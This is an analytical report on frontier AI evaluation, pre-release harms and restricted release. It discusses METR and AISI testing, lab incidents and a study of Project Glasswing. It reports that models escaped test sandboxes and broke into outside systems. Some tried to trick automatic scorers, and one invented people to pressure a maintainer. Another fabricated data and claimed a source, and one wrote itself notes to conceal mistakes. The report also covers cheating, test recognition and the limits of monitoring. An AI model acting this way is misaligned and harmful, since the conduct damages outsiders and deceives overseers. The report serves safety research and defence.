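METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026, before Anthropic announced the model, and published the result in May in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model's time horizon at 50% reliability was at least 16 hours. METR gives only a lower bound because it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its time horizons mainly reflect software engineering, which is related to hacking but not the same.

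Testing a public version could not have shown this because none existed. Anthropic first sold a comparable model, Fable 5, in June. METR and Anthropic therefore had about three months' notice of what customers would soon be able to use, while everyone else had about one month's.

METR concluded in its Frontier Risk Report that agents inside the four companies it studied plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). That conclusion also depends on how each company uses and monitors its agents, which METR could study only because the companies shared private information.

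AISI used simulations to test whether a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, would carry out supply-chain attacks without being asked. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

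The classifiers on the public version of Astra would probably have blocked many of these attacks. Testing that version would have shown how well the classifiers work, but not how often the model attacks without being asked when they are off. The attack rate matters most to anyone who runs Astra without its classifiers, and is not an estimate of how often ordinary customers would see such attacks. AISI published the result on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, so the public learned of it too late to influence the release.

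### Short windows and later checkpoints

Evaluators may have only days before a release, and the hardest tests now take days to run. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range lasted 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A team with one week could complete about four such runs in sequence, or more by running several copies at once. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, but this is probably its fastest run, since its median was 15.4 hours.

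A small computing budget can hide ability in the same way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. AISI had limited each task in its older cyber suite to 2.5 million, which would have stopped that run after less than 4% of the tokens it used.

AISI warned in July that lower-budget tests can understate a model's ability (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). It released a tool called optstop to make better use of a limited budget. The tool continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are stable.

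METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan to assess each company periodically instead of one model at a time, so that assessments depend less on release dates. The Frontier Risk Report was the first industry-wide result. Periodic assessment avoids the rush before a release, but it can miss a model that a company finishes just afterward.

The developer may also keep training a model after the testers have finished. The most direct remedy is to test a later checkpoint, as AISI did for Mythos Preview. When there is no time for another test, evaluators have to rely more on the developer's answers to their questions. METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5 and reported in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading. However, outsiders often cannot verify such answers.

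Even a careful report can leave readers unsure which version of a model the evaluators tested. After METR published its GPT-5 evaluation, Sato clarified that METR had tested gpt-5-thinking and agreed that it would be good to specify this. He noted that the system card was clearer about the version.

### Models that recognise tests or break the rules

If a model acts differently when it recognises a test, the test is a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere. Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on AISI's research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

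A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly to appear less capable. METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of this and concluded that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. This check works only if the developer shares the reasoning and the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance.

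A model might instead behave worse in a test because it thinks nobody will get hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), after Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers.

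They therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This seems right, because a model that mistakes a real situation for a simulation can do as much damage as one that recognises it as real. Behaviour is harder to interpret when the model correctly identifies a simulation.

Cheating is a more common problem. AISI found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and METR found many cases when it reviewed GPT-5's reasoning. Evaluators can't tell from a score alone whether the model solved the task or exploited a mistake in the test, so they have to examine the transcripts. AISI's open-source tool Transect helps them follow an agent's work and decide which parts to read closely.

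### AISI's pause and restart

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in the July exercise acted against real people and organisations online. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work, although it still had to make some security improvements.

AISI had promised three changes before restarting. It tightened its controls on internet access, which evaluators must now justify instead of granting by default. It also began monitoring evaluations as they run. In July, its general security systems had detected the problem only after the agents had acted.

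The third change was to test design. AISI now assumes that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and plans to limit in advance what such a model can do. It also promised extra checks that each task can be solved within the rules, because faulty instructions in some of the July runs had led agents to conclude that theirs could not. Those instructions do not fully explain the rule-breaking, since some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

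AISI continued some of its cyber work during the pause. It tested Astra shortly before the model's release in early September, and the supply-chain attacks it reported that month took place only in simulations.

The new controls may make some results less realistic. AISI had allowed open internet access to match the conditions of a real attack. It aims to preserve the realism it needs, but an agent with fewer connections may score lower, and the results would then understate what attackers could achieve.

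### Tests that have become too easy

By May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had success rates near 100% on the longest tasks in AISI's cyber suite, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the scores would have been too high to calculate a reliable time horizon, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). A larger token budget gives a better picture of what a model can do, but it also makes the test useless sooner.

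AISI responded by building harder tests. One of them, Zero Energy, simulates a company's network. AISI developed it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The simulated company keeps its corporate, management and research systems separate and runs security software on its machines. An agent has to recover a scrambled form of the password for the research network's main administrator account. AISI gave the agents this goal but didn't suggest how to reach it. A model solved the test the first time AISI used it.

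Testers can learn how the best models work through a problem even on a range those models always solve. AISI reports that the agents on Zero Energy formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools or a larger budget might improve the results. But that applies only to the range as AISI ran it. AISI's configuration error had given the agents extra access, and AISI had also switched off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. The models might do worse against a real company that has those protections and a security team. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre similarly warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

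### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer and can see much more than its models. In an essay on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and for embedded evaluators to have "employee-like access", according to an AP report carried by WPXI. In principle, an embedded evaluator could see each checkpoint soon after training and watch how staff use it before launch.

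Anthropic has committed to accepting embedded evaluators. METR's review of the company in autumn 2026 gives some idea of what such evaluators could do, although the review is separate from that commitment and began before it, according to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The scores covered unreleased models, including three that had finished training between July and October.

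METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks:

| Basis for the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
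|---|---:|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the METR team disagreed somewhat but still believed that the pace had doubled.

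METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model thought AI made them about 12 times as productive, on average. Since the models are improving only about twice as fast, either the staff overestimate the benefit or much of their extra output does little to improve the models.

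Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration rose from about 1.7 times to 1.9 when its newest unreleased models were included, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He adds that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there was one jump at Mythos and no change in the underlying pace. The unreleased models make that position much harder to defend.

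A faster pace also widens the gap between unreleased and public models if the delay before release stays the same. With a two-month delay, for instance, doubling the pace from four points a month to eight raises the minimum gap from eight points to sixteen. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks in general, so hacking skill may be improving faster or more slowly.

### What evaluators may publish

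Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

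METR partly addressed this by securing the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where they have to trust METR's reasoning without being able to check it.

METR has used its access to criticise Anthropic publicly. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the company's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automated research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

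## Harm that can occur before public release

An AI model can cause harm before its public release. Someone can steal it or misuse access to it, and it can attack outside systems while its developer's staff are using or testing it. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. A risk assessment that finishes just before launch is too late to prevent such harm, though it is early enough to address misuse by most criminals, who have only public models.

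### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without safeguards or monitoring, as with an open-weight model. The developer cannot cut off the thief's access the way it can close a customer's account.

Acharya and Delaney argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a foreign government may prefer to steal a finished model, because training a leading one costs close to $1 billion and requires chips that US export controls aim to keep from rival countries. A government that waits for the public release remains months behind, so the newest internal model is the most attractive target. It is also the model outsiders know least about. Acharya and Delaney doubt that competition will make companies protect these models well enough, because strong security is expensive, slows research and partly benefits competitors.

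If a thief had copied Mythos Preview on the first day of its internal use, they would have had it for six weeks before most software makers knew it existed.

Acharya and Delaney give three examples of weak security. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers design models. In January 2025 security researchers found a way into the databases of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. None of these was a theft of weights, and no theft of a leading developer's unreleased weights appears to have become public. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a spy agency would keep a theft secret and the developer might never notice it.

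RAND, a research organisation, grades AI companies' security on a scale from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Google has claimed SL2 for Gemini 2.5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading companies at about SL3, which is enough to stop criminal gangs and insiders but probably not a government. Outsiders cannot verify Google's claim or the essay's estimate.

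The essay recommends that companies give stronger protection to any internal model that poses more risk than their best public one. To do this, a company needs a full list of its models, including versions without safeguards and versions that researchers trained to misbehave. Some of these may never go through a capability test because nobody plans to release them.

Companies can also limit how fast data leaves their networks, as Anthropic already does. If a model's weights took up two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte a second (both invented figures), copying them would take about 23 days, which would give the security team time to notice.

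### Misuse by insiders and partners

An employee, contractor or partner can misuse a model without copying it. They may have a less restricted version than customers get, as the Project Glasswing partners did. The developer can still read the logs and close the account if it knows who is using the model.

In one well-known case of unauthorised access, a small group from a private online forum began using Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. According to Fortune (2026), which cites Bloomberg, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. The group still had access when Bloomberg published the story two weeks later.

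The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. But the case shows that the barrier was weak, and a criminal group with the same contacts could have had two weeks with the model.

Better access controls would reduce this risk. A hidden address stops protecting a model once somebody guesses it, so access should require an account that belongs to a named person and has only the permissions they need for their job. Contractors need the same checks as employees. Developers can also look for use that does not fit an account's purpose. The forum group used Mythos Preview regularly, so reviewing traffic from the contractor's systems might have exposed the group.

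### The model's own actions during internal use

Developers often let their models edit code, start jobs on company computers or use the internet. A model can do damage with these permissions if it misreads an instruction, or if it tries another way to finish a task after the permitted way fails. This can happen even if nobody has attacked the company and the model has no hostile goal.

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) catalogues 18 incidents in which AI systems broke rules, and only one comes from ordinary internal use. In that incident, an Anthropic employee's agent started other agents, whose outdated instructions let them skip permission checks. One of them deleted other jobs, probably by accident. Anthropic is the only source for this account, and Lemieux and Abouzeid have little confidence in any explanation of the cause.

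More incidents come from training, when a model may already be working with real websites. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model searching for data on county earnings found a leaked access key online and logged in with it. When it still could not get the data, it made up nine values and claimed to have copied them from a chart.

The research lab Transluce found that agents on similar tasks had looked for security weaknesses in three public data providers after normal requests failed. None of the attempts succeeded, and Transluce links two of them to OpenAI. The agents were doing ordinary research tasks, so a developer that takes precautions only during cyber tests would miss this kind of behaviour.

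There is no known case of serious harm to outsiders from ordinary internal use. But Lemieux and Abouzeid could count only incidents that someone had noticed and disclosed, so their list cannot show how often such incidents happen.

The most direct remedy is to assess a model before giving it broad permissions, then monitor it while it works. Partial monitoring can be slow to find a problem. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes wrote instructions for later stages of its own work, telling itself to conceal mistakes. OpenAI's monitor read 20% of the samples and caught this six weeks later. Even a perfect monitor that reads 20% of runs has an 80% chance of missing any single harmful run.

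### Attacks during tests

When evaluators run a cyber test with the safeguards off, the main protection for everyone else's computers is the test environment.

In July 2026, models in an internal cyber test at OpenAI got around the controls that kept them off the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages through a shared software store, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

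Lemieux and Abouzeid's timeline suggests that OpenAI could have stopped the intrusion. Agents first reached the internet on 26 May, and an OpenAI team noticed problems around then, but the company did not respond adequately. On 4 July the agents caused an outage, and OpenAI's repair happened to erase the agents' messages. Four days later they were communicating again, and the main intrusion took place from 10 to 12 July.

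Investigators disagree about why the agents did it. Hugging Face thinks they were looking for the answers to the test. METR found that they were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. According to OpenAI, most already had the right answer but had wrongly concluded that the scorer also required a particular method.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), says that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Irregular had built the test environments. A misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left the environments connected to the internet, although the prompts stated that the models had no internet access.

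In the incident with the most serious impact, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems ran it. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

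The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so at least one went unnoticed for about three months. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the victims, and neither had detected the intrusion. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

AISI's incident took place from 25 to 28 July. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 21%, went beyond the task. This rate is a poor guide to how often it would happen elsewhere, partly because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and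 AISI found no resulting harm.

Other companies had similar failures. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Meta's Muse hacked another company after a configuration error in a test by Irregular, and Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May. Google disclosed the Gemini break-ins only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

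The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI involved both unreleased and public models:

| Incident | Model | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Internal research model | Unreleased |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public by the time of OpenAI's disclosure, but tested with reduced safeguards |
| Anthropic | Early version of Opus 4.6 | Unreleased; the finished model came out the next month |
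| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | Probably unreleased, since Anthropic regularly runs these tests before release |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | Not available to the public in this form |
| Anthropic | Internal research model | Unreleased |
| AISI | Mythos 5 | Selected partners only; the public had Fable 5, the same model with safeguards |
| AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public, but tested without its cyber classifiers |

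OpenAI never intended to release its research model and has since deactivated it (OpenAI, 2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites an unnamed source who said that a second unreleased model also took part. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not intend its research model for general release either. An assessment tied to a release date would not have covered these models, because they had no release date.

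### What AISI learned about Mythos 5

In November, Järviniemi and colleagues published a study of why Mythos 5 had attacked real people. During a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation.

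After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet even with 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling it not to attack, that fell to 3 of 25 runs.

One of Mythos 5's poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated was a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks even when their reasoning was poor, but they could not confirm this without details of the training.

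To find out whether the problem was specific to Mythos 5, they ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason the models gave when they did not:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---:|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
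| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but this was mostly because of practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have attempted it.

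The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because those models more often recognised that their behaviour was being tested and may have held back for that reason. Astra's result is also uncertain, because it stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, and it might act differently in a real environment.

The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In its September review of the incidents, Anthropic reports recreating the Mythos 5 attack in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, far above their rates in AISI's scenarios. The two studies used different set-ups and counted different actions, so neither gives a general rate of misbehaviour. In both, Mythos 5 was the worst of the models tested, and other models sometimes behaved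 the same way.

All of AISI's evidence comes from hacking exercises, and Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim that it applies to other kinds of work. They also relied on the models' reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drives the models' behaviour.

### Were these failures of containment?

A simpler explanation is that the testers built poor test environments. Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, told Conger in *Autonomous Threat* that OpenAI seemed not to have created an adequate sandbox. In July Anthropic likewise described its first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On this view, the remedy is better test security, and assessing the models' capabilities earlier would add little.

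Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents. AISI had chosen to allow internet access and has since restricted that access further. Verified isolation and live monitoring would probably have prevented more harm in 2026 than any additional capability test.

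Testers need some idea of what a model can do to decide how strong its sandbox should be. OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox by exploiting a flaw that nobody knew about. A sandbox that holds a less capable model may not hold one that can find such flaws. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". An up-to-date estimate of what the new models could do might have prompted AISI to reconsider.

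By September, Anthropic had also changed its view, concluding that its models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated and that some of them had acted recklessly. A configuration error had given them the opportunity to do so. The internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but Opus 4.7 continued. Anthropic warns that the internal model may have stopped partly by luck, since it continued the attack in most replays.

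Monitoring can fail for related reasons. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught this behaviour, but a separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it also treated the model's false claim that everything was simulated as true.

Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that its models might behave this badly, because it had never tested them on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. A company therefore still needs good containment even if it assesses its models early.

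### What to do before the riskiest tests

The difficulty is that measuring a model's hacking ability means letting it hack something. But some tests are much safer than others, so a developer can start with those and use the results to prepare for the rest:

1. Protect the weights and restrict access from the first capable checkpoint, since theft does not depend on any test.
2. Run short cyber tasks on machines with no network connection. These give a rough minimum estimate of ability.
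3. Test the model's behaviour in simulations that never carry out its commands, as Järviniemi and colleagues did. If the model attacks outsiders there, the developer should assume that it might do so elsewhere. If it does not, the developer has learned less, because the model may have recognised the test.
4. Choose the containment for a model somewhat better than the results suggest. People should check every route to the internet themselves, tell the model which systems are in scope, and give it a way to stop if the task is impossible.
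5. Only then run long attacks with the safeguards off, under live monitoring by people who can end the test.

The first three steps should also come before wide internal use, even if no law or company policy requires an assessment at that point. They may also need to come before more training. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said the delay would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

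## Restricted release and whom it delays

A developer that finds dangerous hacking ability in a new model can deliberately create a cyber gap by giving the model to defenders before anyone else. During this head start, the defenders look for flaws in their own software, write and test fixes, and get users to install them. Attackers who later obtain a similar model should find fewer flaws to exploit.

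Restricted release protects users from a given flaw only if they install the fix in time. Suppose a software company needs one month to find and fix a flaw, and its customers take up to two more months to update. A four-month lead over attackers would protect nearly all of them, and a one-month lead almost none. Shipping a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw and then attack anyone who has not updated.

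### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic counts itself among the twelve launch partners of Project Glasswing, along with Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also promised to donate $4 million to open-source security organisations, on top of the usage credits for participants. It expected partners to search for vulnerabilities, test compiled programs without seeing their source code, and try to break into their own systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*.

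IBM joined in May. In June, Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations from more than 15 countries and from sectors such as healthcare and energy, all of which first had to meet security requirements (Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*). Companies controlled from China or Russia could not join because Anthropic's terms bar them from using any of its models. The entry checks mattered because Anthropic monitored how members used the model but did not block any uses.

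OpenAI's Daybreak programme relies more than Glasswing does on limiting which requests the model will answer. In OpenAI's test of advanced cyber requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed hardly more for approved defenders in the Blue tier than for the public. Only the Red tier, with its specially trained models, therefore gave defenders much of a head start in the most offensive kinds of testing. That head start also depended on Sol's safeguards working, because the public could already buy access to Sol, whereas Glasswing relied on keeping Mythos Preview away from attackers.

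### How Glasswing changed disclosures

The best evidence on whether a head start works comes from Mosk's November 2026 study of Glasswing. Mosk compared the twelve launch partners and IBM with 267 Chinese technology firms, from six months before the launch to six months after it. The Chinese firms could not use Anthropic's models at any point in that period, so they show roughly what might have happened without access.

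His main outcome is the number of vulnerabilities in a firm's products that became public each month. Most come from the CVE List, the international register of software flaws, and a few from China's national database. He also recorded how severe the flaws were, who found them, how fast vendors fixed them and whether attackers used them. The calculation is a difference-in-differences: it takes the proportional change at the Glasswing firms and subtracts the change at the Chinese firms. In Mosk's notation,

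log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × (Glasswing firm with access) + error,

where *N* is a firm's disclosures in a month. The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, and the month effect removes changes that affect everyone. His estimate of *β* is 0.784, which means that disclosures rose to about 2.2 times the level expected without access. That is roughly 36 more per firm per month, from a starting average of 29.

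| Outcome and comparison | Change at Glasswing firms | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| All flaws, against Chinese firms | +119% | +46% to +228% |
| High-impact flaws, against Chinese firms | +151% | +66% to +278% |
| All flaws, allowing for earlier access to Opus 4.6 | +63% | +3% to +158% |
| All flaws, against 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | +40% | −5% to +107% |
| All flaws, pretending the launch came a year earlier | −3% | −21% to +18% |

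The intervals are based on Mosk's standard errors, which could be too small because only 13 firms had access. A method designed for so few firms gives an interval of 40% to 242% for the first row, so the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The firms do not seem to have been clearing a backlog. The median time between reserving a CVE number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited longer than three months did not change. Flaws found by the firms' own teams rose from about 4 to 32 per firm per month. Reports from outsiders also roughly tripled, which is harder to attribute to Mythos Preview because outsiders did not have it.

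Mosk found no sign that vendors took longer to fix flaws reported by outsiders, but this finding covers only flaws that vendors fixed and made public. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month, so a backlog of undisclosed flaws may have been building.

The study does not show a clear fall in attacks. The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms (standard error 0.4), from 1.4%, a decline Mosk calls suggestive. But the number of exploited flaws stayed at about 6.5 a month across all Glasswing firms, so the share fell mainly because the total number of disclosed flaws grew. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate rise or fall. The study does show that defenders removed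 many flaws that attackers were not yet using. It would take longer to show whether this prevented attacks, because attackers had probably prepared many of that summer's exploits before the launch.

### Was Mythos Preview the cause?

Anthropic chose the Glasswing firms, and they differ from the Chinese firms in more than access to Mythos Preview. They are much larger, follow different disclosure rules and could already use Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Allowing for Opus 4.6 cuts the estimate to 63%, with an interval that nearly reaches zero. This is probably the better estimate of what Mythos Preview added beyond the public models of the time.

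The comparison with large non-Chinese firms such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe is fairer in some ways, because these firms could use the same public models. It shows an increase of only 40%, and the interval includes zero. However, Mosk had to end this comparison in May, since any of these firms might have joined Glasswing in June. Oracle, for example, went from about 28 disclosures a month before the launch to more than 700 from June. The comparison therefore covers only two months, and the effect measured against the Chinese firms also grew after the first two months.

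A change in Chinese policy could have produced a false effect if officials had begun to withhold reports of flaws in Chinese products. Mosk looked for signs of this and found the opposite: after the launch, Chinese vendors published more flaws in their own products (62 a month, up from 46), and more independent researchers received credit for finding flaws in Chinese products. He can't rule out that some flaws never reached any public database.

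Two other features of the study's design probably make its main estimate slightly too low. The study counts March as a month before access, although the launch partners already had the model then, and some researchers who had studied the partners' code moved to other firms' code, including Chinese code. But the partners also received usage credits from Anthropic, and no comparison in the study separates the effect of the model's skill from the effect of so much free computing or of the attention that security teams gave the project. Mythos Preview very likely contributed to the increase, but its own share could be well below the main estimate.

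### A model with attackers one generation behind

Mosk's study covers one lead, given to one group. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between three players to explain more generally when a lead helps. An AI lab first decides how long to keep a new model from attackers. A defender and an attacker then race over one or more flaws in weekly rounds, for up to 48 weeks.

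The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which users take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or else work backwards from a patch that the defender has shipped. Each step succeeds in a given week with a probability that depends on the player's AI model. If a step succeeds with probability *κ*, it takes 1/*κ* weeks on average, so the average time to finish is the sum of 1/*κ* over the steps. With the paper's probabilities for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the times for a single flaw are as follows, leaving out the attacker's option of working from a patch:

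| Who has which model | Defender ships a patch after | Attacker has an exploit after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model doubles the attacker's lead from about a week and a half to three weeks, while giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead. Landolt and colleagues therefore conclude that the defender's welfare depends on the gap between the two sides and hardly at all on the level they share.

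Welfare here is the negative of damage, minus a small amount for the defender's work. One unit is the damage from exploiting an unpatched flaw for a week. When the attacker and defender both move from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, welfare barely changes (from −13.79 to −13.22), while attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34. If the attacker instead stays at Opus 4.6 while the defender has Mythos Preview, welfare improves to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26.

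A permanent gap would also keep the model off the market, so the lab weighs the benefit of a lead against a weekly penalty for delay. With two flaws, the best lead is 24 weeks. It improves welfare by 3.48, nearly as much as the permanent gap, and lowers attack frequency to 0.27. With one flaw, the best lead is 12 weeks. Neither length is a reliable guide for a real release, because the best lead changes with the number of flaws and the delay penalty is an assumption.

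The probabilities are also guesses. Landolt and colleagues gave benchmark results to five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different security expert, and averaged their estimates. When they varied the estimates at random, giving defenders a lead remained the best policy in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair of models.

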